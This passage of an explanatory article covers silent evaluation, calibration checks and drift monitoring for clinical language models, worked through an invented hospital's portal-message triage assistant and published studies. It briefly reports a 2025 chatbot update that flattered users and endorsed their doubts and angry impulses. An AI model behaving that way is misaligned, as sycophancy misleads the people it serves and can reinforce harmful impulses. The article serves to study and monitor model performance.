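# Silent evaluation and recurring calibration checks for clinical language models after deployment

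## What silent evaluation, calibration and drift mean in clinical use

Silent evaluation and recurring calibration checks are two ways for a hospital to find out whether a language model works on its own patients. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text in reply to a request. In a silent evaluation, the hospital runs the model on live cases and hides the outputs from everyone who could act on them. In a calibration check, staff compare the probabilities the model outputs with what turns out to be true, and repeat the comparison for as long as the model is in use. Statisticians developed both methods before language models existed, for clinical risk models, which calculate a patient's chance of a disease from data such as age and blood results.

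### Where hospitals use language models

Generative AI, software that writes new text, spread through US hospitals in about a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used it, up from 32% in 2024. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals also used it to generate messages for the patient portal, the website or app through which patients write to their doctors (42%), to generate discharge summaries (34%) and to summarise charts for nurses at handover (33%). The pattern in Brussels was similar. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, built an assistant into the record system of a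 university hospital. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation.

The number of hospitals that let a language model suggest treatment is harder to determine. In the US survey, 54% reported using AI for clinical decision support, but that category includes conventional prediction software as well as language models. The survey also found that 41% used AI to recommend treatments, which it classified as prediction.

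These uses differ in how directly they affect the patient. A suggested drug or test can affect treatment immediately, while sorting messages and triaging phone calls affect how soon patients get care. *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* (TechTarget) reports that providers at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group replied nearly 17 hours faster when a language-processing tool flagged high-priority messages. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to a nurse fell by nearly two-thirds.

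Clinicians see draft replies before patients do, so the drafts' effect depends on how carefully clinicians read them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that, in a 2024 study of GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, 58% of drafts were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. Summaries can also cause harm, although they look the most harmless. For example, a handover summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can lead to the wrong prescription, even though the model recommended nothing.

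### An invented example, and the terms it needs

The example throughout is an invented hospital whose patients send 2,000 portal messages a month. Of these, 100 are urgent, meaning a clinician should review them the same day, and the other 1,900 can wait. A language-model assistant reads each message and estimates the probability that it needs same-day review.

That number is an event probability, the stated chance that something is true of the patient. Answer confidence is instead the chance that the model's answer is correct. An assistant that answers "not urgent" with 95% confidence has in effect assigned an event probability of 5% to the message being urgent.

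Someone has to establish which 100 messages were urgent. The judgement or outcome that counts as correct is the reference label; here it might be the verdict of two experienced nurses who read the message without seeing the assistant's number. The choice of label can change the results considerably. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues had five neurologists mark 503 messages to an epilepsy clinic as urgent or not, then gave the same messages to six language models. On the 384 messages where all five neurologists agreed, five of the six models caught every urgent one. When the researchers used the majority verdict instead, which added the 119 disputed messages, the share of urgent messages that GPT-5 Mini caught fell from 100% to 78%. The published rates imply 13 urgent messages under the first rule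 and about 60 under the second. Most of the urgent messages in that clinic were therefore ones that at least one neurologist had marked as not urgent, and a score that excludes them overstates the models' performance.

In the example, silent evaluation means that the assistant scores all 2,000 messages for a month while the nurses work through the inbox as usual, without seeing the scores. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, note that the procedure is also called a silent trial, shadow trial or shadow evaluation. The key condition is that outputs do not affect care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a system that processes real clinical data alongside normal work, while nothing it produces enters the medical record or influences a decision.

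Discrimination and calibration are separate properties of a model's scores. Discrimination is how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the messages given a 20% probability of being urgent should prove urgent.

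A model can have either property without the other. Take ten messages, two of them urgent, and two imaginary tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each of the 2 urgent messages | 8% | 90% |
| Probability given to each of the 8 other messages | 1% | 60% |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Urgent messages expected from the stated probabilities | 0.24 | 6.6 |
| Urgent messages in fact | 2 | 2 |
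| Messages at or above 10% | none | all ten |

Both tools rank the messages perfectly, scoring the urgent message higher in all 16 possible pairs of an urgent and a non-urgent message. But a clinic that reviewed every message scoring 10% or more would miss both urgent ones with Tool A and gain nothing from Tool B, which would send every message to the nurses. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example using a real ovarian cancer model. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. Conversely, a tool that gave each of the invented hospital's 2,000 messages a probability of 5% would match the overall urgent rate exactly but be useless for sorting them.

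The 10% in the table is an action threshold, the probability at which an output triggers a step in care. Van Calster and colleagues call this a decision threshold and explain that setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, while 5% means accepting up to nineteen. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about the harm of intervening unnecessarily and the harm of missing a patient who needs intervention.

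Once a hospital sets a threshold, it can count the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the invented hospital sets the threshold at 10%, and in one month the assistant flags 300 messages, including 90 of the 100 that are urgent. It has missed 10 urgent messages and raised 210 false alarms.

- Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the assistant flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged messages that are urgent: 90 of 300, or 30%.
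- F1 combines the two in one figure, twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45.

The PPV is only 30% because urgent messages are rare. In the epilepsy study, where about 3% of messages were unanimously labeled urgent, GPT-5 caught every urgent message and still had a PPV of 21%. Accuracy is misleading here because the assistant classifies 1,780 of the 2,000 messages correctly, or 89%, while a tool that never flagged anything would classify 95% of them correctly.

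F1 has a different fault in that it treats sensitivity and PPV as interchangeable. A tool with a sensitivity of 30% and a PPV of 90% also has an F1 of 0.45, but it misses 70 urgent messages a month instead of 10. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their requirements. These were that a measure should give the correct probabilities the best score on average, and that it should either leave out the consequences of mistakes or weigh them properly.

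Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. If 20 of every 100 messages scored at 20% prove urgent in January and 35 do in June, the assistant's calibration has drifted, even if it still ranks messages as well as before. The cause may be a change in the patients, the hospital's data or the model itself. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaging model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

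### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Most published scores for medical language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with known answers. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a particular clinic, for several unrelated reasons.

A benchmark may measure only one of the properties that matter. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduced a test in which models sort patient messages by urgency, which is very close to the task in the invented hospital. Sorting tests discrimination, so a model could score highest and still behave like Tool A.

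People also write differently from examiners. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial in which models named the right condition 95% of the time from complete, doctor-written descriptions, but only 34% of the time when members of the public used them for help, which was no better than people managed without a model. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with the users' own words lowered accuracy to 83%, and letting the exchange run over several turns lowered it to 64%. The last 30 points were lost between the model's answer and the user's decision. Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each step depends on the order in which the steps are taken, and that the figures may not carry over to other settings. The breakdown still helps show what a silent evaluation can detect. It can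 expose the first kind of loss, because the model receives real messages with their omissions and odd phrasing, but not the last, because users never see the outputs. A tool that holds a conversation, like the Duke voice agent, is hard to run silently at all, since what the caller says next depends on what the agent has just said.

Clinicians have the same problem as the public. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above doctors who used conventional resources, while doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points above them, a difference that could be due to chance. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the model assess each one independently before the model combined their opinions. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The paper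 concludes that evaluations should cover the whole deployed configuration, meaning the model together with its prompt, access to records, tools and surrounding workflow.

Sometimes a system fails for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that had specialist-level accuracy on past images but failed in Thai clinics because poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out.

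Published studies also tend to cover old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The average gap between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about four months to about eighteen. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested one from a family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. A hospital that buys a current model will therefore rarely find strong published evidence about it, and has to produce some of its own.

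### The order of the checks

Before launch, the invented hospital runs the assistant silently for a month or more. The assistant scores every message, but the staff handling the messages don't see the scores. Reviewers supply reference labels, which the hospital uses to measure the assistant's sensitivity, PPV and calibration on its own patients. McCradden and colleagues list other things to settle at this stage, including risk thresholds and whether the tool fits the workflow. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI and no formal guidelines for conducting one. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the clinical truth on site.

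After launch, the assistant becomes the live model, the version whose outputs staff see, and the checks recur at set intervals. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, which proposes a way to comply with the European Union's AI law, lists input drift, the distribution of outputs, confidence calibration, error rates and software updates among the things to monitor. Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. In Brussels, Griot and colleagues saw users send less feedback once the assistant had become routine, and concluded that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as user feedback. Live checks are also harder to interpret than silent ones, because nurses now act on the scores, which changes some of the outcomes the hospital would use to judge those scores.

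When the supplier offers a new model or the hospital rewrites the prompt, the new version becomes a candidate and gets its own silent run. It scores the same incoming messages as the live model, but the nurses see only the live model's scores. A better ranking alone does not justify switching. Suppose the candidate ranks messages exactly as the live model does but gives each one half the probability. The 10% threshold would then flag only messages that used to score 20% or more, and the nurses would see fewer urgent messages on the day they arrived, even though nobody had decided to change the policy.

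## Why a clinical language model's performance changes after launch

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers, stay the same until someone replaces them. If the invented hospital's message assistant gets worse, either someone has changed part of the software, or the patients, the medicine or the staff have changed. Besides the weights, the software includes the vendor's safety rules, which determine which requests the model refuses; the serving software, which routes each request to a machine and turns the model's calculations into text; and the prompt, which holds the standing instructions that go with every message. Many systems also retrieve documents, such as guidelines, and add them to the prompt.

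A hospital can narrow down the cause by keeping a stored test set, for example 200 old messages with reference labels, and running it through the whole live system every month. The inputs never change, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the software. If the answers hold steady while accuracy on new messages falls, the cause is something other than the software.

| What changed | Answers to the stored messages | Trace on live messages |
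|---|---|---|
| Patients or documentation | Same as before | Inputs look different; probabilities run too high or too low |
| Vendor's weights or safety rules | Different from one date onwards | Sudden shift in scores, format or refusals |
| Vendor's serving software | Different in some runs, or in none if the fault is rare | Scattered odd answers that are hard to reproduce |
| Prompt or retrieved documents | Different from the date of the edit | Shift that matches an entry in the change log |
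| Medical knowledge | Same as before, but some are now wrong | Answers that fit the old guideline |
| How staff use the tool | Same as before | Different requests, or different actions after the same output |

### Patients and documentation

The mix of patients may change, for example towards younger people, while the signs of urgency stay the same (covariate shift). The share of urgent cases may rise, as in an outbreak (label shift). The right answer for the same patient may also change because a guideline or local rule has changed (concept shift). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains these three types of shift.

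A rise in urgent cases can ruin a model's calibration without changing its discrimination. Suppose a winter virus doubles the invented hospital's urgent messages from 100 to 200 in 2,000, but the wording of urgent messages stays much the same. The assistant still flags 90% of the urgent messages and 11% of the others, and its AUROC does not change. But the odds that a message is urgent have risen from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 2.1. If the assistant was well calibrated before, a message that it scores at 10% now has a 19% chance of being urgent. Messages that score between 5% and 10% now exceed the 10% risk at which the hospital wanted a nurse to look at them, but the assistant does not flag them.

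Older risk models, which were not language models, have followed this pattern. Guan, Bates and Zhou describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which discrimination held steady while calibration deteriorated. In another study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, models that predicted death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year and then declined gradually.

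Changes in documentation can affect performance faster. If a portal update starts cutting messages off after 500 characters, the assistant will immediately start scoring longer messages without their endings. The review distinguishes gradual decline from failures of this kind, in which a single incomplete or unreadable input can produce a confident wrong answer.

### Changes on the vendor's side

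A hospital that uses a model hosted on the vendor's servers does not control when the model changes, and the name on the contract may stay the same when it does. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then received five major updates since its launch.

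The clearest clinical measurement comes from a heart-disease trial in China. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 321 follow-up calls and asked it five questions about each, such as whether the patient had died, been hospitalized or had surgery. They asked the same questions on three dates. Experienced follow-up staff had set the reference labels by listening to the recordings. Specificity in the table is the share of cases labelled negative that GPT-4 also reported as negative.

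| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference labels | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-4's overall agreement barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but the share of real events it missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false positives fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. Missing more real events could be dangerous in a tool that looks for urgent messages, even if it raises fewer false alarms. Comparing two dates cannot show which change at the vendor was responsible, but the design is a good one for hospitals to copy because it kept the inputs and labels fixed.

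The best-known report of drift dates from 2023 and is not about medicine. Researchers found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Zhang (2026) still cites this drop in *Same Name, Moving Target* to warn against pooling studies of "GPT-4" as if it were one system. Critics objected that the test confused changed behaviour with lost ability. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, so a fall to 51% may mean only that the model has begun to do this. The same researchers found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran when copied directly fell from 52% to 10%, but correct code also fails that test if the model adds commentary around it.

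The objection matters more when a hospital is fixing a problem than when it is detecting one. Suppose the assistant starts writing a sentence of advice where the inbox software expects only a number. The flags stop working, although the assistant's estimates may be as good as before, and a small edit to the prompt may be enough to restore the flags.

Bugs in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into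 replies to English questions. The third, in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

Anthropic took weeks to find these faults. Its evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. A hospital checking a small sample would have had little chance of doing better. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a random sample of 100 answers has a 45% chance of including none of them. The faults also clustered, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next request sent there too.

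The usual defence against unannounced updates is version pinning, in which the hospital specifies a dated snapshot of the model instead of a general name. Zhang points out that authors following TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, should state the model's name, version and snapshot date. Pinning keeps the weights fixed, but it would not have prevented Anthropic's bugs, which arose in routing and word selection. Consumer apps generally do not offer pinning, and a pinned model gets no newer medical knowledge.

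It is harder to establish whether vendors ever alter a dated snapshot. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) ran the same experiment on one GPT-4o snapshot in May and June 2026, got opposite results, and attributed the difference to a silent update. But the requests went through a reseller, and another run on 27 June gave results like those from May, so this is weak evidence that the vendor changed the snapshot. A hospital that sees a sudden change should check its own systems and any intermediary before blaming the vendor.

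### Edits to prompts and documents

Companies that build products on a model can change its behaviour without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three examples from the company's programming tools in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. A change meant to save money had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. The company also added a line to the prompt telling the model to keep its final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

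Anthropic's new prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after launch. Customers who accessed the models directly with their own prompts saw no change. A hospital could make a similar change to a prompt without anyone regarding it as a change to the model. For example, an instruction to keep nurses' handover summaries under 100 words might please readers but occasionally cause a summary to omit a penicillin allergy.

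Retrieved text goes into the prompt, so editing the document library also changes the prompt. If someone adds a new sepsis guideline without removing the old one, the search may return both.

### Medical knowledge that goes out of date

When a clinical guideline changes, the correct answer may change even though the software has not. The stored test set will not reveal this problem by itself because its reference labels also become outdated, so someone has to revise them.

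Early tests found that models' medical knowledge was often out of date. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 on 512 questions where Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had changed its conclusion. The models gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time.

In a later test that included GPT-5, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of old and new guidelines (*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*). GPT-5's answer matched the current guideline 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, but it declined gradually by year rather than dropping sharply where the model's training data ended. This is probably because older recommendations have had longer to spread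 through the text that models learn from. Vladika and colleagues found direct support for this explanation in one model's open training data, where older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than recent ones. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model has learned a guideline just because the guideline came out before the model's training ended.

Letting a model search the literature does not reliably improve its accuracy. When Guan, Jin and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two literature search tools, accuracy on current guidelines rose by 5.6 points with one and fell by 3.2 with the other. In one failure they traced, the search returned the right guideline along with other documents that contradicted it.

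Giving a model the right text does not fully solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the updated evidence for 1,709 guideline revisions. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. This is a strict standard, and 91.6% of the answers were still clinically correct. An incomplete answer might, for example, leave out a condition on who should get the treatment. An LLM judge did the main grading. Two clinicians also checked 300 answers from a much smaller model. They too found that answers often reflected a revision without including all of it, and they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong.

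Hospitals know when guidelines change, so they can rerun the affected test cases in the week a new guideline takes effect, instead of waiting for the next routine check.

### How staff use the tool

Results can change when staff start using the assistant differently, even if its outputs stay the same. In the invented hospital, the assistant misses 10 urgent messages a month. At first the nurses still skim the unflagged messages each morning and catch most of those 10. After six months of good experience, they leave the unflagged messages until the afternoon. The assistant's sensitivity is still 90%, but more patients with urgent messages now wait.

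What people ask the model to do can also change. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that individuals may write private prompts for tasks that the hospital has never tested and does not monitor. They also list over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks, and note that a failing model is harder to switch off when staff have lost the habit of doing the task themselves. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper offers no measurements of them. To detect such changes, a hospital has to record what staff type, what the model answers, and what staff do next.

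### Telling drift from chance

The same model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so one early difference can lead to a different conclusion. Engineers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software should always choose the most probable word, but Anthropic found in December 2024 that a fault on one type of chip occasionally dropped that word.

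A model's answers to the same case can vary widely. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, tested four models on 107 cases that specialists at a Korean hospital had discussed at meetings on liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer. Each model chose among five options, such as surgery or chemotherapy, four times per case, each time in a new session. The later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of comparisons for Gemini 3 Pro and in 30.2% for GPT-4o. Which model agreed best with the specialists depended on whether the team counted each model's first answer or its most frequent one. The researchers did not log exact dates, and testing each model took weeks, so an update may account for some of the differences.

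Studies that ask a chatbot each question once, wait, and ask again cannot separate change over time from the variation between repeated runs. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, put 12 thyroid cases to three chatbots twice, 11 months apart. ChatGPT changed 4 answers, Copilot 5 and Gemini 7. At the rates that Jo and colleagues measured, one would expect between 1.5 and 3.6 of the 12 answers to change even with no time between the two rounds. The comparison is rough because the cases and models differ, but run-to-run variation could account for most of ChatGPT's four changes. Gemini's seven are less surprising because Google had moved it from version 1.0 to 2.5 in the meantime.

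Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues (2026) showed 300 X-rays to three models in December 2025 and again a month later. GPT-5.2's F1 fell only slightly, from 80.5% to 80.2%, but the model reversed 12 decisions, eight from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was equally stable, but the model reversed 19 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 32. The standard test for paired results found no significant change in any of the three models because it measures only whether reversals in one direction outnumber those in the other.

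Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. A net loss of four correct decisions in 300 is 1.3 percentage points, but the paper reports a 5.2-point loss of accuracy for GPT-5.2. The other two models show similar mismatches, so the exact counts should be treated with caution. Even so, an average can hide reversals, because those in opposite directions cancel out even though each one changes the report on a patient's arm or leg.

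A hospital needs several runs on each date to separate drift from chance. Suppose it runs the 200 stored messages through the assistant twice on one day in January, and the flag differs on 6 of them. Those 6 differences give a baseline for how much the flags vary by chance. If a February run differs from a January run on 7 messages, the difference is close to that baseline. If it differs on 25, something in the software has probably changed, though the hospital needs a formal test to decide how large a difference should count as drift.

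### Whether the old assumption of decay still holds

Hospitals monitor conventional risk models because they expect them to become less accurate. Developers train such a model for one task on the records of one population, and its accuracy falls as later patients come to differ from that population. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to general language models, which were not trained for a particular clinical task in a particular population and so have no original population from which patients can drift. They expect such a model to behave differently with different patients, but not in a predictable direction. They argue that a hospital can instead overfit the prompt, the context and the workflow.

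The published evidence does not settle why a clinical language model's performance changes after launch. In the review by Guan, Bates and Zhou, the long-term studies of changing patient populations all examine conventional models. The review's evidence of drift in language models is of a different kind. For example, GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions months later.

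The argument looks much stronger for summaries than for event probabilities. A summary's faithfulness depends mainly on the chart being summarised, and a new mix of patients need not affect it. The winter-virus calculation, however, did not depend on how the assistant was trained. Any tool that processes one message at a time, without information on how common urgent messages currently are, will understate the risk when their share doubles. The hospital also chose its prompt and its 10% action threshold using an earlier season's messages, which gives the system something like an original population. The old expectation therefore still holds for probabilities, and a hospital that stopped checking calibration because of this argument would be making a mistake.

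Kellogg and colleagues also propose grouping tasks by capability, such as summarisation, translation or classification, and monitoring each group together. A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and checking each separately is costly and can miss a weakness they share.

The paper's example is an imagined hospital that uses one model to write summaries of hospital stays, notes from recorded consultations, and discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from all three, but too rarely for a pattern to show in any one. Pooling the errors shows that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital adds a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem in all three tasks.

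The example has no figures, but invented ones show how the pooling works. Suppose reviewers check 400 documents a month for each of the three tasks and normally find important omissions in four of them, or 1%. One month they find eight in each task. Chance alone would produce eight or more in a single task about one month in 20, so nobody would investigate one task's result. Across all three tasks, there are 24 omissions instead of the expected 12, and chance would produce a total that high less than once in 500 months.

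Pooling results across tasks makes a fault harder to detect when it affects only one of them. If omissions rise to 12 in the discharge instructions and stay at four in each of the other two tasks, chance alone would produce a discharge count that high in about one month in 1,000. It would produce the pooled total of 20 in about one month in 50. For this reason, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend separate tests and pass marks for each type of risk. In their small trial on programming tasks across several Claude models, database and login code stayed stable while the formatting of structured data broke, which an overall score could have hidden.

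The two designs are compatible, because a hospital that records each error with its task, model and input length can count the same errors by task and pooled across tasks. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own checks. Their scheme groups the message assistant's task, triage of portal messages, with medical coding as classification. A fault that cuts off long inputs would probably appear in both tasks, and pooling would help to find it. But accurate billing codes don't show whether a message scored at 10% still has a 10% chance of being urgent, so triage also needs its own calibration check.

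## How a silent evaluation is run and what such runs have found

A silent evaluation can show how well the assistant handles current patients, which a stored test set cannot do because it holds old messages. A stored test set can still reveal that the software has changed. Much of the work in a silent evaluation consists of decisions that the hospital should make before the assistant receives the first message.

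### What to settle before the run

The hospital has to test one fixed version of the system. For a language model, that means fixing the dated snapshot, the prompt, the document library, the temperature setting and the number of times the model runs on each case. The number of runs is easy to overlook. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. To detect and grade them, it runs the model three times and uses a further call to settle disagreements. On old notes, this version detected side effects with an F1 of 0.92. A version that ran the model only once had an F1 of 0.78 and cost about half as much, saving a cent per note. A hospital that silently tested the first version and launched the second would know little about the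 system its staff were using.

Pass criteria should also be written down before anyone sees a result, because people can find reasons to accept almost any result afterwards. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional model silently for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. For 1,052 admissions, it predicted whether a child with heart disease would stay longer than three days. The model was right 88% of the time on the test set and 77.6% in the silent run, so its error rate nearly doubled. The paper describes the silent results as consistent with the test set. The model may still have been accurate enough for planning beds, but without a minimum set in advance, nobody can say whether it passed.

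The invented hospital might require its assistant to flag at least 85% of urgent messages and no more than 350 messages a month in total, because the nurses have limited time. It could add a calibration criterion, for example that the number of urgent messages among those scored between 10% and 30% should be close to the number the scores predict.

The run has to be long enough to test these criteria. If the assistant flags 90 of 100 urgent messages in a month, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 94%, and the bottom of that range would fail. Three months at the same rate would narrow the range to between 86% and 93%. The seasons matter too, because a run that ends in September doesn't test the assistant on the winter virus. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned a six-month run for a model that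 predicts deterioration in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. They wanted to include rare events and see how performance held up over time. With about 200 admissions a month, the run could cover up to 1,200 children.

### Copying the inputs and recording every attempt

The assistant has to receive each message as it stood when it arrived. Someone who rebuilds the input from the record a month later may include facts that nobody had at the time, such as a blood result filed that evening or the nurse's reply. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) write in *STEP* that tests on old data can mislead partly because a model may depend on information that is missing when it has to make a live prediction.

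STEP is a program for running silent evaluations in pathology. Three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from images of tissue slides. At set intervals, the program searches the hospital's systems for new cases. Successive searches overlap in time, so to avoid scoring a slide twice, the program computes a key from the slide's identity and location and the model's name and version, and skips any slide whose key is already in its database. It gives every other slide a run number and stores the result, the time taken and any error under that number. Staff can attach outside information, such as a laboratory result, to the same number weeks later. If the model crashes or returns something unreadable, the program records a failed run.

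The same design would work for patient messages, but the key would need to include more. A new prompt or an edited guideline changes a language-model system without changing the model's name. For every message, the invented hospital should therefore log the prompt version, the full text of any document the system retrieved, the model's raw reply, and the number the software extracted from that reply. Staff can then use those records to work out whether a wrong score came from the model, from an outdated guideline, or from software that misread a correct reply.

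The result can depend on whether the evaluation counts messages that the assistant fails to process. Suppose the assistant cannot process 60 of the month's 2,000 messages, perhaps because they contain photographs, and 8 of the 60 are urgent. It flags 83 of the 92 urgent messages that it does process, or 90%. But that is only 83% of all 100 urgent messages, which is too low to meet the hospital's criterion.

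Speed also matters, because a flag that arrives too late for staff to act on is no use. When Tonekaboni and colleagues tested their software on signals from bedside monitors, half of the data took less than five seconds to pass through it, but one item in ten took more than a minute. That delay would be harmless for portal messages but could matter in intensive care.

### Hidden outputs and independent labels

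Outputs can leak by accident. Hospital software may write a score into the record by default, sort a worklist by it, or include it in a manager's weekly report. The safest place for the scores is a separate database that the staff treating the patients cannot open. Dividing the work between people also helps. In the study of infants' kidneys described in *The silent trial*, a research team recorded the model's predictions while the clinic's team, who could not see them, treated the infants as usual.

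The people who supply the reference labels should not see the system's outputs either, because they will tend to agree with them. In an experiment by Gallifant and colleagues, seventeen research staff labelled clinical notes, some with the system's suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, the staff's agreement with one another on the severity of current side effects rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of correct labels rose much less, from 76% to 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The staff had apparently converged on the system's answers more than on the right ones. If such labels served as the reference in a silent evaluation, the system would look accurate partly because the reviewers had copied it.

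The Toronto protocol deals with this by controlling the order of events. An evaluator walks to the bedside, scans a code, and enters an estimate of the child's risk. The screen shows the model's estimates over time only after the evaluator has entered one. The evaluator then drags the model's latest estimate to the level that seems right and writes down the reason. The evaluator's first estimate serves as an independent label, and comparing it with the later one shows how much the display swayed the evaluator.

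To avoid waiting for the outcome that ultimately matters, a silent run can measure an earlier outcome that is correlated with it, as *AI as an intervention* suggests. For the message assistant, two nurses can judge within a day whether a message needed same-day review, whereas finding out whether the patient ended up in hospital might take weeks.

### Consent, and hidden outputs that reveal danger

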